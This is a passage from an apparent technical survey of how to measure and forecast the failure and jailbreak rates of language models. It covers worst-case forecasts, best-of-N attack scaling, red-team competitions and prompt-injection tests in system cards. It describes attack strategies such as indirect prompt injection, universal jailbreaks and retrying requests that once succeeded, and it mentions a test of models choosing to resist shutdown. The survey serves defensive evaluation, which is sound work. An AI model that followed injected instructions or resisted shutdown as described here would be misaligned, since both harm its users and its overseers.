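A developer would like to know how bad the worst request will be among those it hasn't tested. Let F(t) be the share of tested requests whose failure probability is no higher than some threshold t. If n new requests come independently from the same source as the tested ones, then

chance that at least one of them exceeds t = 1 − F(t)^n

If 1% of tested requests exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will exceed it, and with 1,000 new requests this is practically certain. In earlier forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for a request's failure probability. Angell and colleagues could replace this stand-in with a direct estimate.

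To test the prediction, the researchers split their 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this was a fairly easy test because a random split puts some wordings of nearly every request in both parts. It shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of familiar requests, but new topics could be harder. The formula also assumes that the source of requests stays the same, and attackers have no reason to keep it the same.

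### Why the measured ratios are small

The ratios of worst-group to average failure rates in the language studies range from just above 1 to 3.1, far below the 726 in the invented example. This is partly because of the 1/w_g limit, which means that ten languages with equal shares can't give a ratio above 10.

Real traffic isn't divided equally among languages. The next table shows Deng and colleagues' ratios for the unintentional condition, recalculated for two hypothetical shares of English traffic, with the rest split evenly among the other nine languages.

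| Share in English | ChatGPT, average | ChatGPT, worst ÷ average | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, worst ÷ average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (as in the test) | 9.2% | 3.1 | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.6% | 18 | 1.5% | 8.7 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 39 | 1.0% | 13 |

Each language has the same failure rate in every row. If a developer had taken its average from a mostly English test, that average would have been much further from the worst group's failure rate than the published table suggests.

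Every request in these sets is also supposed to be harmful, while most ordinary traffic isn't. If only one request in 1,000 were of this kind and the others never led to such failures, all the ratios would be 1,000 times higher, or about 18,000 for ChatGPT in the middle row. Differences of several orders of magnitude are easiest to find between harmful and harmless requests, but they are also least surprising there, because developers know that harmful requests are the risky ones and test them separately. A developer who does that but ignores language could still be wrong by a factor of 3 to 40 in the ChatGPT example.

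The worst group's measured rate can also be too high by chance, because the highest of several noisy figures tends to be one that chance has raised. In the small test of Llama 3.1-8B, the five languages other than English had between 5 and 8 failures each out of 75. Five languages with the same true rate would usually differ by more than that, so nobody can tell from these figures which is the worst. Testing the apparent worst group again on new requests would remove the bias.

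Changing the judge can affect the measured failure rate as much as changing the language. GPT-4o mini's measured rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2 as the judge. Native speakers who checked 945 translations from Deng's set also found problems in 11% of them, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A model rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or nearly so, including a question about how to stop criminals using one's credit card.

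### Groups outside the test set

A fixed test set can only reveal differences between the groups it includes. Deng's ten languages did not include Twi, for example, so its failure rate had to be measured separately. Redrawing the groups can also change which one is worst, so a set divided by language may miss a weakness that depends on topic or phrasing.

Zhang and colleagues' statistical model offers some help with untested languages. It gives the chance of a safe answer as

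σ(a × [(r + d) − (b + g + s)])

where r is how robust the model is in general and d is an adjustment for the language. On the other side, b is the difficulty of the request, g is the difficulty of the language, and s is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. The factor a measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

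When the researchers left out one language and predicted its results from the other nine, the predictions had an AUC of 0.875. The model presumably does this well because difficult requests and fragile systems tend to remain so in a new language. But AUC measures only how well the predictions rank the answers, so the predictions could all be far too optimistic about the new language and still get the same score. The extra difficulty s is also unknown until someone tests the language, and an attacker would most like to find the combinations where s is high.

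A fixed set of requests also can't supply the shares w_g, because its authors decided how many requests to include from each group. Developers can estimate the shares from their own logs, at least for groups they can recognise. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating ordinary users and estimating how often their requests lead to harmful answers. This would improve the estimate of the average failure rate, but the simulation would rarely generate the requests an attacker would choose.

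## Experiments on repeated attempts and forecasts of the worst request

A developer might test a model on 1,000 requests before release, and users may then send it billions. Even if none of the tested requests produces a failure, some of the later ones probably will, because there are so many more of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to use the test results to forecast the worst of the later requests.

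Their method uses the request-level failure probability, which a developer can measure before the request has caused a failure in use.

### Three measures of risk

Let p_i be the failure probability of the i-th of n requests. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

worst-query risk = the largest p_i

behaviour frequency = the share of requests with p_i above a chosen threshold

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

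The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the system answers each request once. Two invented systems that each receive 10,000 requests show how much the measures can differ when the average is the same.

| | Every request fails once in 10,000 tries | One request always fails, the rest never do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100% |
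| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 0% | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

Both systems produce one failure per 10,000 requests on average, but only the second has a weak request for an attacker to find.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Q(n) is the failure probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast the worst-query risk among n requests. A test of 1,000 requests gives a direct estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but it is too small to estimate Q(90,000) directly.

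To get there, they first convert each failure probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each is. With 1,000 requests, the top score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth a one-in-100 event. Through these ten points they fit a straight line by ordinary least squares:

ln(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

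Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

score that one request in n reaches = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting this score back into a probability gives Q(n).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score is nearly linear in that score when the score is high. Jones and colleagues offer only an informal argument that failure scores should be of this type, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

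Suppose one test request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by 3/4. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 3/4 again. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 requests is therefore 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 178. For 100,000 requests it is about 1 in 49, and for a million about 1 in 18.

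### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tried this on models from 2024 that are now out of date. They chose ten chemical and nine biological substances, all dangerous, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for information about each. For four models, they then calculated how likely each request was to produce one particular harmful sentence. They used the model's word probabilities instead of collecting answers, so they knew the true probability for every request.

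The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of the requests and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. The baseline's forecast for the extreme requests depends largely on the many ordinary ones.

The table gives the mean errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The aggregate-risk figures come from tests of 1,000 requests.

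| | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large but better than the baseline's 250. The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average for the mean error to reach 1.7. The mean error was usually around two orders of magnitude with 100 test requests and between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000.

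Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance. The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

The chance that a model produces one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, since the model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 requests and checked them for useful information. The forecasts had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no request is worse than the worst one in the test. When no test request failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast failure rate was also above one half in three cases out of four.

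The researchers also tried the method on failures that no user was seeking. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model when building a product on it, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to resist being shut down. The mean error in forecasting the worst system prompt was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model may behave differently when it isn't choosing between two given options.

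These forecasts all assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. The design of the misuse experiment guaranteed this, because the same model wrote both sets under the same instructions and the simulated attackers never changed their approach after a refusal. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and that real adversaries may adapt. They hope that for many risks past requests resemble future ones. If so, a developer can take test requests from its own logs or a small trial release.

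That hope is reasonable for accidents. For misuse, the forecast describes an attacker who keeps drawing requests from a source the developer has already sampled and then reuses the best one. This matches real attackers much more closely than the average failure rate does, but it leaves out those who use a different source or learn from refusals.

### A group too rare for the test

The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays exactly the same. Group C in the three-group example receives 0.1% of benign traffic, so

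chance that m test requests include none from C = 0.999^m

This is 37% for a test of 1,000 requests and 90% for a test of 100.

Suppose for simplicity that every request in a group has the same probability of failure, equal to the group's failure rate. If 1,000 test requests include none from C, the ten highest scores all belong to requests from B, which fail once in 10,000 tries, and nothing in the data suggests that worse requests exist. The next 90,000 requests will include about 90 from C, each of which fails once in 20 tries, so the forecast of the worst-query risk is 500 times too low. Missing C affects the estimated average failure rate much less. The estimate is about 0.000019 instead of 0.000069, which is less than four times too low.

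If the test included one request from C, anyone who looked at the scores would see the problem, but the fit would still be wrong because the other nine points would come from B. A tester needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one from C, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of including ten. For a group with a millionth of the traffic, both numbers are a thousand times larger.

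Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic", measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast based on 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050, although the researchers had split the prompts at random.

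They also separate the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise, because the highest test scores are partly a matter of luck. With ten scores and the usual way of estimating how rare each one is, noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. The second is curvature in the true relationship, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from leaving a rare, risky kind of request out of the test, which always lowers the forecast.

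A developer can't remove the third part by fitting the line better if scores on common requests barely predict scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast results on the second from results on the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In two artificial settings, a game in which a language model must keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The worst-case risk also fell, by about as much as when they trained the model directly to reduce risk. The benefit presumably extends only to kinds of input that are in the training set or similar to those in it, so an attacker with a new kind could still surprise the developer.

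Others have tried to measure the individual failure probabilities more precisely. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding its own method's estimates into forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. More precise estimates should reduce the noise, but even precise measurements of requests from A and B give no information about C.

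### Many tries at each request

An attacker who wants one particular thing may care less about the worst of many requests than about the result of repeated attempts at one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that result with a method called SABER.

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, an attack program writes a new version of a harmful request for each try, the model answers, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Let θ be the chance that one try at a given request succeeds. Because the wording changes with each try, θ is an average over versions of the request, whereas Jones and colleagues measured fixed inputs. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two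 parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β).

For a request with a known θ, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives an exact result:

chance that N tries all fail = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, this is very close to

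Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^−α

The attack success rate after N tries therefore falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to N^−α. Making ten times as many tries reduces this shortfall by 90% if α is 1, but by only about 20% if α is 0.1.

A tester makes n tries at each request, fits α and β to the numbers of successes, and extends the measured rate with the formula

success rate after N tries = 1 − (1 − success rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

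For example, if attacks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.5, the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is about 87%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two judges, and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and the older Llama-3.1-8B. They tried each request 10,000 times in each of the 12 combinations to establish the true success rates. From only 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline.

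The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If attacks on a request succeed once in 500 tries on average, there is an 82% chance that 100 tries will all fail, and the baseline then treats the request as impossible to attack. Yet an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. SABER avoids much of this error because its fitted distribution allows for requests with a low but positive θ.

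The ranking of attacks can change with the attempt budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply single-try success rates of 27% for one attack method and 15% for another. The second had overtaken the first by 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries the measured rates were 75% for the first and 93% for the second. The first had an α of 0.16 and the second 0.37. In Feng and colleagues' formula, as in these results, a smaller α makes the risk grow more slowly, although they write at one point that a small α makes it grow quickly.

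They also reversed the calculation to predict how many tries an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three cases they predicted 197, 382 and 466 tries, and the true numbers were 223, 320 and 484. These predictions are useful for deciding how many tries a rate limit should allow.

The Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, failed in two and was borderline in one, though the predictions remained fairly accurate even when it didn't pass. The basic formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds, because a Beta distribution gives zero probability to a θ of exactly zero. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the success rate levels off at 1 − π, and Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula for this case. A few hundred tries may not be enough to tell which version is right, and the difference between them grows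 with N, so a forecast for a million tries would be much less trustworthy than one for 1,000.

The fitted values of α and β are specific to one set of requests, one attack method, one model and one judge. Feng and colleagues warn that the forecasts may change if the requests do. They also assume that tries are independent, so the formula doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### When a few requests cause most of the failures

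Different attackers can have very different chances of success against systems with the same average failure rate. For example, three hypothetical systems each fail on 1% of tries on average. In the first, every request has a 1% probability of failure. In the second, the failure probabilities follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with α = 1 and β = 99. In the third, they follow Beta(0.1, 9.9), which is far more uneven. The requests are fixed, and the tries are independent.

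| | All at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure probability of the median request | 1% | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| Success within 1,000 tries at one random request | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| Success within 1,000 tries, with a new random request each time | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Lowest failure probability among the top 1% of requests | 1% | 4.5% | 15% |
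| Chance that a request that has just succeeded once does so again | 1% | 2% | 10% |

An attacker who can only repeat one randomly chosen request does worst against the most uneven system. Half of the requests make that system fail less than once in 16,000 tries, so 1,000 tries at one of them will usually achieve nothing. Overall, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with 1,000 tries and only 50% with 10,000, compared with 91% and 99% against Beta(1, 99).

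If the attacker draws a new request at random for each try, only the average failure rate matters. Each try succeeds with probability 1%, however unevenly failures are spread across requests.

An attacker who can choose the request benefits when failure rates vary more between requests. If the attacker repeats any request from the 1% most likely to cause a failure, the first success takes at most 22 tries on average in the second system, Beta(1, 99), but fewer than seven in the third, Beta(0.1, 9.9). These requests account for 5.5% of all failures in the second system and about 22% in the third.

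The last row of the table shows that such an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which requests are weak. Trying random requests until one succeeds takes 100 tries on average in all three systems. A success is more likely to come from a weak request than from a strong one, so the attacker can then retry the request that succeeded. Under a Beta distribution, the system's expected failure probability on a request that has succeeded on its only try is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). This is 2% for Beta(1, 99) and 10% for Beta(0.1, 9.9). In the most uneven system, retrying that request is therefore ten times as likely to work as trying a random one.

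Whether unevenness helps or harms security therefore depends on how much choice an attacker has, and few attackers are limited to one random request. Someone who needs a particular piece of information has less choice than someone who only wants to embarrass the developer, but can still reword the request, and rewording made a large difference in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

### What a clean test shows about attackers

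Every figure in these forecasts can change if the requests come from a different source. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research laboratory of the security firm APIsec, Kaur (2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on the procedure testers use to elicit harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample.

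In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They tested ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers only. They defined an artificial distribution of prompts and approached the rare behaviour in stages. At each stage they kept the prompts that led to the most extreme answers, recorded the share kept, and generated new prompts whose answers were at least as extreme. Multiplying the shares gives the overall probability. For example, if three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the final set crosses the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. This can take as few as 200 answers. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions for the same behaviour,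 and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

The same caution applies when a test finds no failures. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent requests produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.57% for requests drawn in the same way. In the three-group example, 520 requests from benign traffic have a 96% chance of producing no failures. The developer could correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below 0.57%, even though C's failure rate is 5%. To show with 95% confidence that C's rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 requests drawn from C with no failures.

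Kaur notes more generally that failures may be confined to inputs that the test almost never includes but that someone else sends almost all the time. Without some assumption linking the two sets of inputs, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on that person's failure rate. A developer can support such an assumption for ordinary users by drawing the test from recent traffic. Supporting it for attackers is much harder, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to check it against.

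A clean test is more informative about attackers if the testers would probably have succeeded against a weak system. Let q_1 be the chance that their procedure produces a failure if the model is dangerous, and q_0 the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent runs without a failure,

new odds that the model is dangerous = old odds × [(1 − q_1)/(1 − q_0)]^n

In one of Kaur's illustrations, the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model 90% of the time (q_1) and against an acceptable model 10% of the time (q_0). A single clean run then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. With a fixed set of prompts that cause failures once in 1,000 times on a dangerous model and once in 2,000 on an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a clean run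 does not change the odds.

To use this formula, a developer needs to estimate q_1, which it can do by running the same procedure on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that success rate, an outsider can't tell whether testers found nothing because the model they were testing is hard to attack or because their attacks were weak.

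## Tests with attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier tries, or knowledge of the defence, to choose the next input. Tests with such attackers provide the closest evidence to real misuse that anyone can collect in advance, because the testers shift their efforts towards whatever the system handles badly. Government evaluators, competition organisers and developers have published many such tests since 2025.

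### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives the amount of time experts needed to defeat a system's safeguards. This is one version of the effort measure that Littlewood and colleagues wanted. AISI is a government body that works with the leading developers. Its staff posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks. They counted an attack as strong if the model under attack answered about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

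| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, same kind of misuse | 30 minutes | Over 10 times as long |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

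The two models were released six months apart, and the newer one took the tester about 40 times as much work to defeat. The tester used a publicly known weakness against the older model but needed a new attack for the newer one. Comparing only success rates would miss most of this difference, because the finished attack worked 98% of the time on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

Getting the same model to help with biological misuse took 30 times as long as getting it to help with other misuse. An attacker who would accept any failure therefore needs ten minutes, while one who specifically wants biological help needs five hours. AISI explains that developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one kind of request, and that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block.

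AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. In 2026, it found one for the cyberattack safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. Six hours is close to the best result for biological safeguards in 2025, so in at least one system, protection against cyber misuse may now be about as strong as protection against biological misuse was then.

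These times are for skilled specialists, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. AISI withholds the models' names in its comparisons, so outsiders can't compare the times with the same models' failure rates on fixed tests.

### Competitions open to the public

The security company Gray Swan has run large competitions with AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models working as agents that could use tools to carry out tasks. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a specified policy. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. But every model failed repeatedly on every kind of violation the organisers had targeted, so the success rate by kind of violation was 100%.

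Attackers succeeded more often with indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. For breaches of confidentiality, indirect attacks succeeded in 29.8% of user sessions and direct ones in 7.8%. A session could contain several attempts, which is presumably why both figures exceed 3.4%.

When the organisers replayed attacks from the competition as a fixed test, the success rate within ten queries was close to 100% for most models, including some that had not taken part. A fixed test usually understates what an adaptive attacker can do, but this one gave a much higher success rate than the live attempts. The live rate was lower because it counted all the attempts made while searching for attacks that worked, whereas the replay used attacks that others had already found.

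That advantage didn't last, and by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on this fixed test because its Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a second competition, with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants could try an attack in several chats, with immediate feedback, before submitting it. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks, so 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These can't be shares of submissions, because the overall rate can't be higher than every model's rate.

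The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of false ones, so participants, unlike real attackers, could not go straight to models with a bad reputation. Ten of the 13 models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, so their rates may be different in normal use.

### One attempt, ten or two hundred

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a fixed test and adaptive tests of indirect prompt injection. In all of them, an attack succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instruction.

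The fixed test uses 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen by the organisers because they worked on many models. In the coding test, Shade, an automated Gray Swan attack tool that improves with practice, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The browser test uses attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and a program checks whether the harmful action took place. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. Extended reasoning was turned on, and the additional safeguards Anthropic adds in its products were absent.

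| | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, within 200 attempts | Browser, within 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 17.5% | 7.0% |

Sonnet 5 has the worst result of the four on the fixed attacks and the best in both adaptive tests. Its lead over Opus 5 is only six scenarios in coding and two environments in the browser, so it could be due to chance. Chance can't explain Mythos 5's browser result. The fixed attacks succeed against Mythos 5 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts, so their success rate within ten can't be higher. The browser figure is more than 20 times that. Some of this gap may come from the browser setting rather than from better attackers. A customer who saw only the fixed test would still have thought Mythos 5 nearly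 as safe as Opus 5 for browsing.

In another test, where models operated a computer through its graphical interface, the average hid a weak group. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, and 0.54% of them, or about 15 of 2,800, succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, so its success rate was about 7.5%. That is 14 times the average, the highest ratio possible with 14 groups of equal size.

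Successes cluster in the coding test too. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.56% of attempts. If every attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have produced at least one success in about 27 of them, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

Older Claude models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor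 of the rate for 200 attempts, a problem that SABER, the forecasting method of Feng and colleagues, tries to solve.

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each try may expose them. The product safeguards also make attacks much less likely to succeed. With the strongest set on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments.

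The coding test may make new models look better than they are, because Shade had practised on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 might have had a success rate above 0.56%. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported a public bounty programme in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

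### How much the attacker's skill matters

HackerOne and Hack The Box, two companies that organise security testing and training, ran a ten-day contest in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. If a developer had asked one randomly chosen player to test the last defence, there is about a 66% chance that the player would have failed to defeat it, even though about 74 players succeeded.

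In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) replaced the human attackers with language models to measure the effect of skill more systematically. They removed the tendency to refuse from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 pairs. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attacking model could try up to 25 prompts, and it received the target's answer and a grade after each one. A separate judge model then decided whether any attempt had worked. The researchers repeated this with four attack methods and kept the highest success rate for each pair.

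As a measure of ability they used the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to attack. The researchers turned each score s into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target they then fitted

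log-odds of success within 25 attempts = k × gap + b

The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so each extra point of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. The next table applies the formula to the strongest attacking model, which scored about 62%, and to a human expert, whose score Panfilov and colleagues assumed to be 89.8%.

| Target's score | Success rate, attacker at 62% | Success rate, attacker at 89.8% |
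| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

Against a target that scores 80%, the weaker attacker would have a success rate of 9% and the stronger one 64%, with the same requests and number of attempts. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the system. It also goes out of date when better attacking models appear, even if the system stays the same.

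The figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations, and Panfilov and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The four methods don't imitate the way human attackers use what they learn from one request in the next. A weak model with special training might attack far better than expected from its exam score. The study used open models that are now old as attackers, and better attack methods shift the whole curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their scores, probably because of intensive safety training.

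Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve. AISI's data give little support for that. When AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes resistance mostly to how much work a developer puts into its safeguards, and the early Llama models fit that explanation well. The evidence is stronger for the effect of an attacker's skill on a given target, because the study measured that effect separately for each target.

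### Why the rates don't line up

The success rates in this section have different denominators, including attempts, chats, sessions and scenarios. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for reasons like this. They consider two rates comparable only if the quantities they estimate can sensibly be compared and each test measures its quantity accurately.

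Their main example concerns an old model, Llama 2. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival's. But it got 392 answers to each request with its own method and counted a success if the best of them was harmful, while the rival method got one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds 98% of the time over 392 independent answers. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller version of Llama 2 a set of plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each. With the model's answers set to vary widely, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries.

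The judge is a second source of trouble. If α is the true success rate,

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of unsuccessful attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of unsuccessful ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks clearly worse only because the judge's mistakes differ between the two.

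A judge's mistakes matter more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.5%, a judge that correctly counts 90% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts gives a measured rate of about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the successes it counts are false. Anthropic's browser test largely avoids this problem because a program can check whether an agent has carried out a particular action, but it is harder to check automatically whether an answer about weapons is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same answers and found that the choice of method could change the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer.

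The requests used in a test may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven others were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The study that used this set had reported attack success rates above 80% in the political category as a weakness of OpenAI's models.

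Stopping rules can also distort a rate. In the search for group C, an attacker who stopped at the first success had a rate of 0.025%, while one who continued to 1,000 successes had a rate of 4.2%. Deleting exact duplicates reduces this effect, but an attacker can still submit the same attack with a few words changed. AISI's times depend on a stopping rule too, because they measure only the time to the first strong universal attack, and a second might take much more or much less time.

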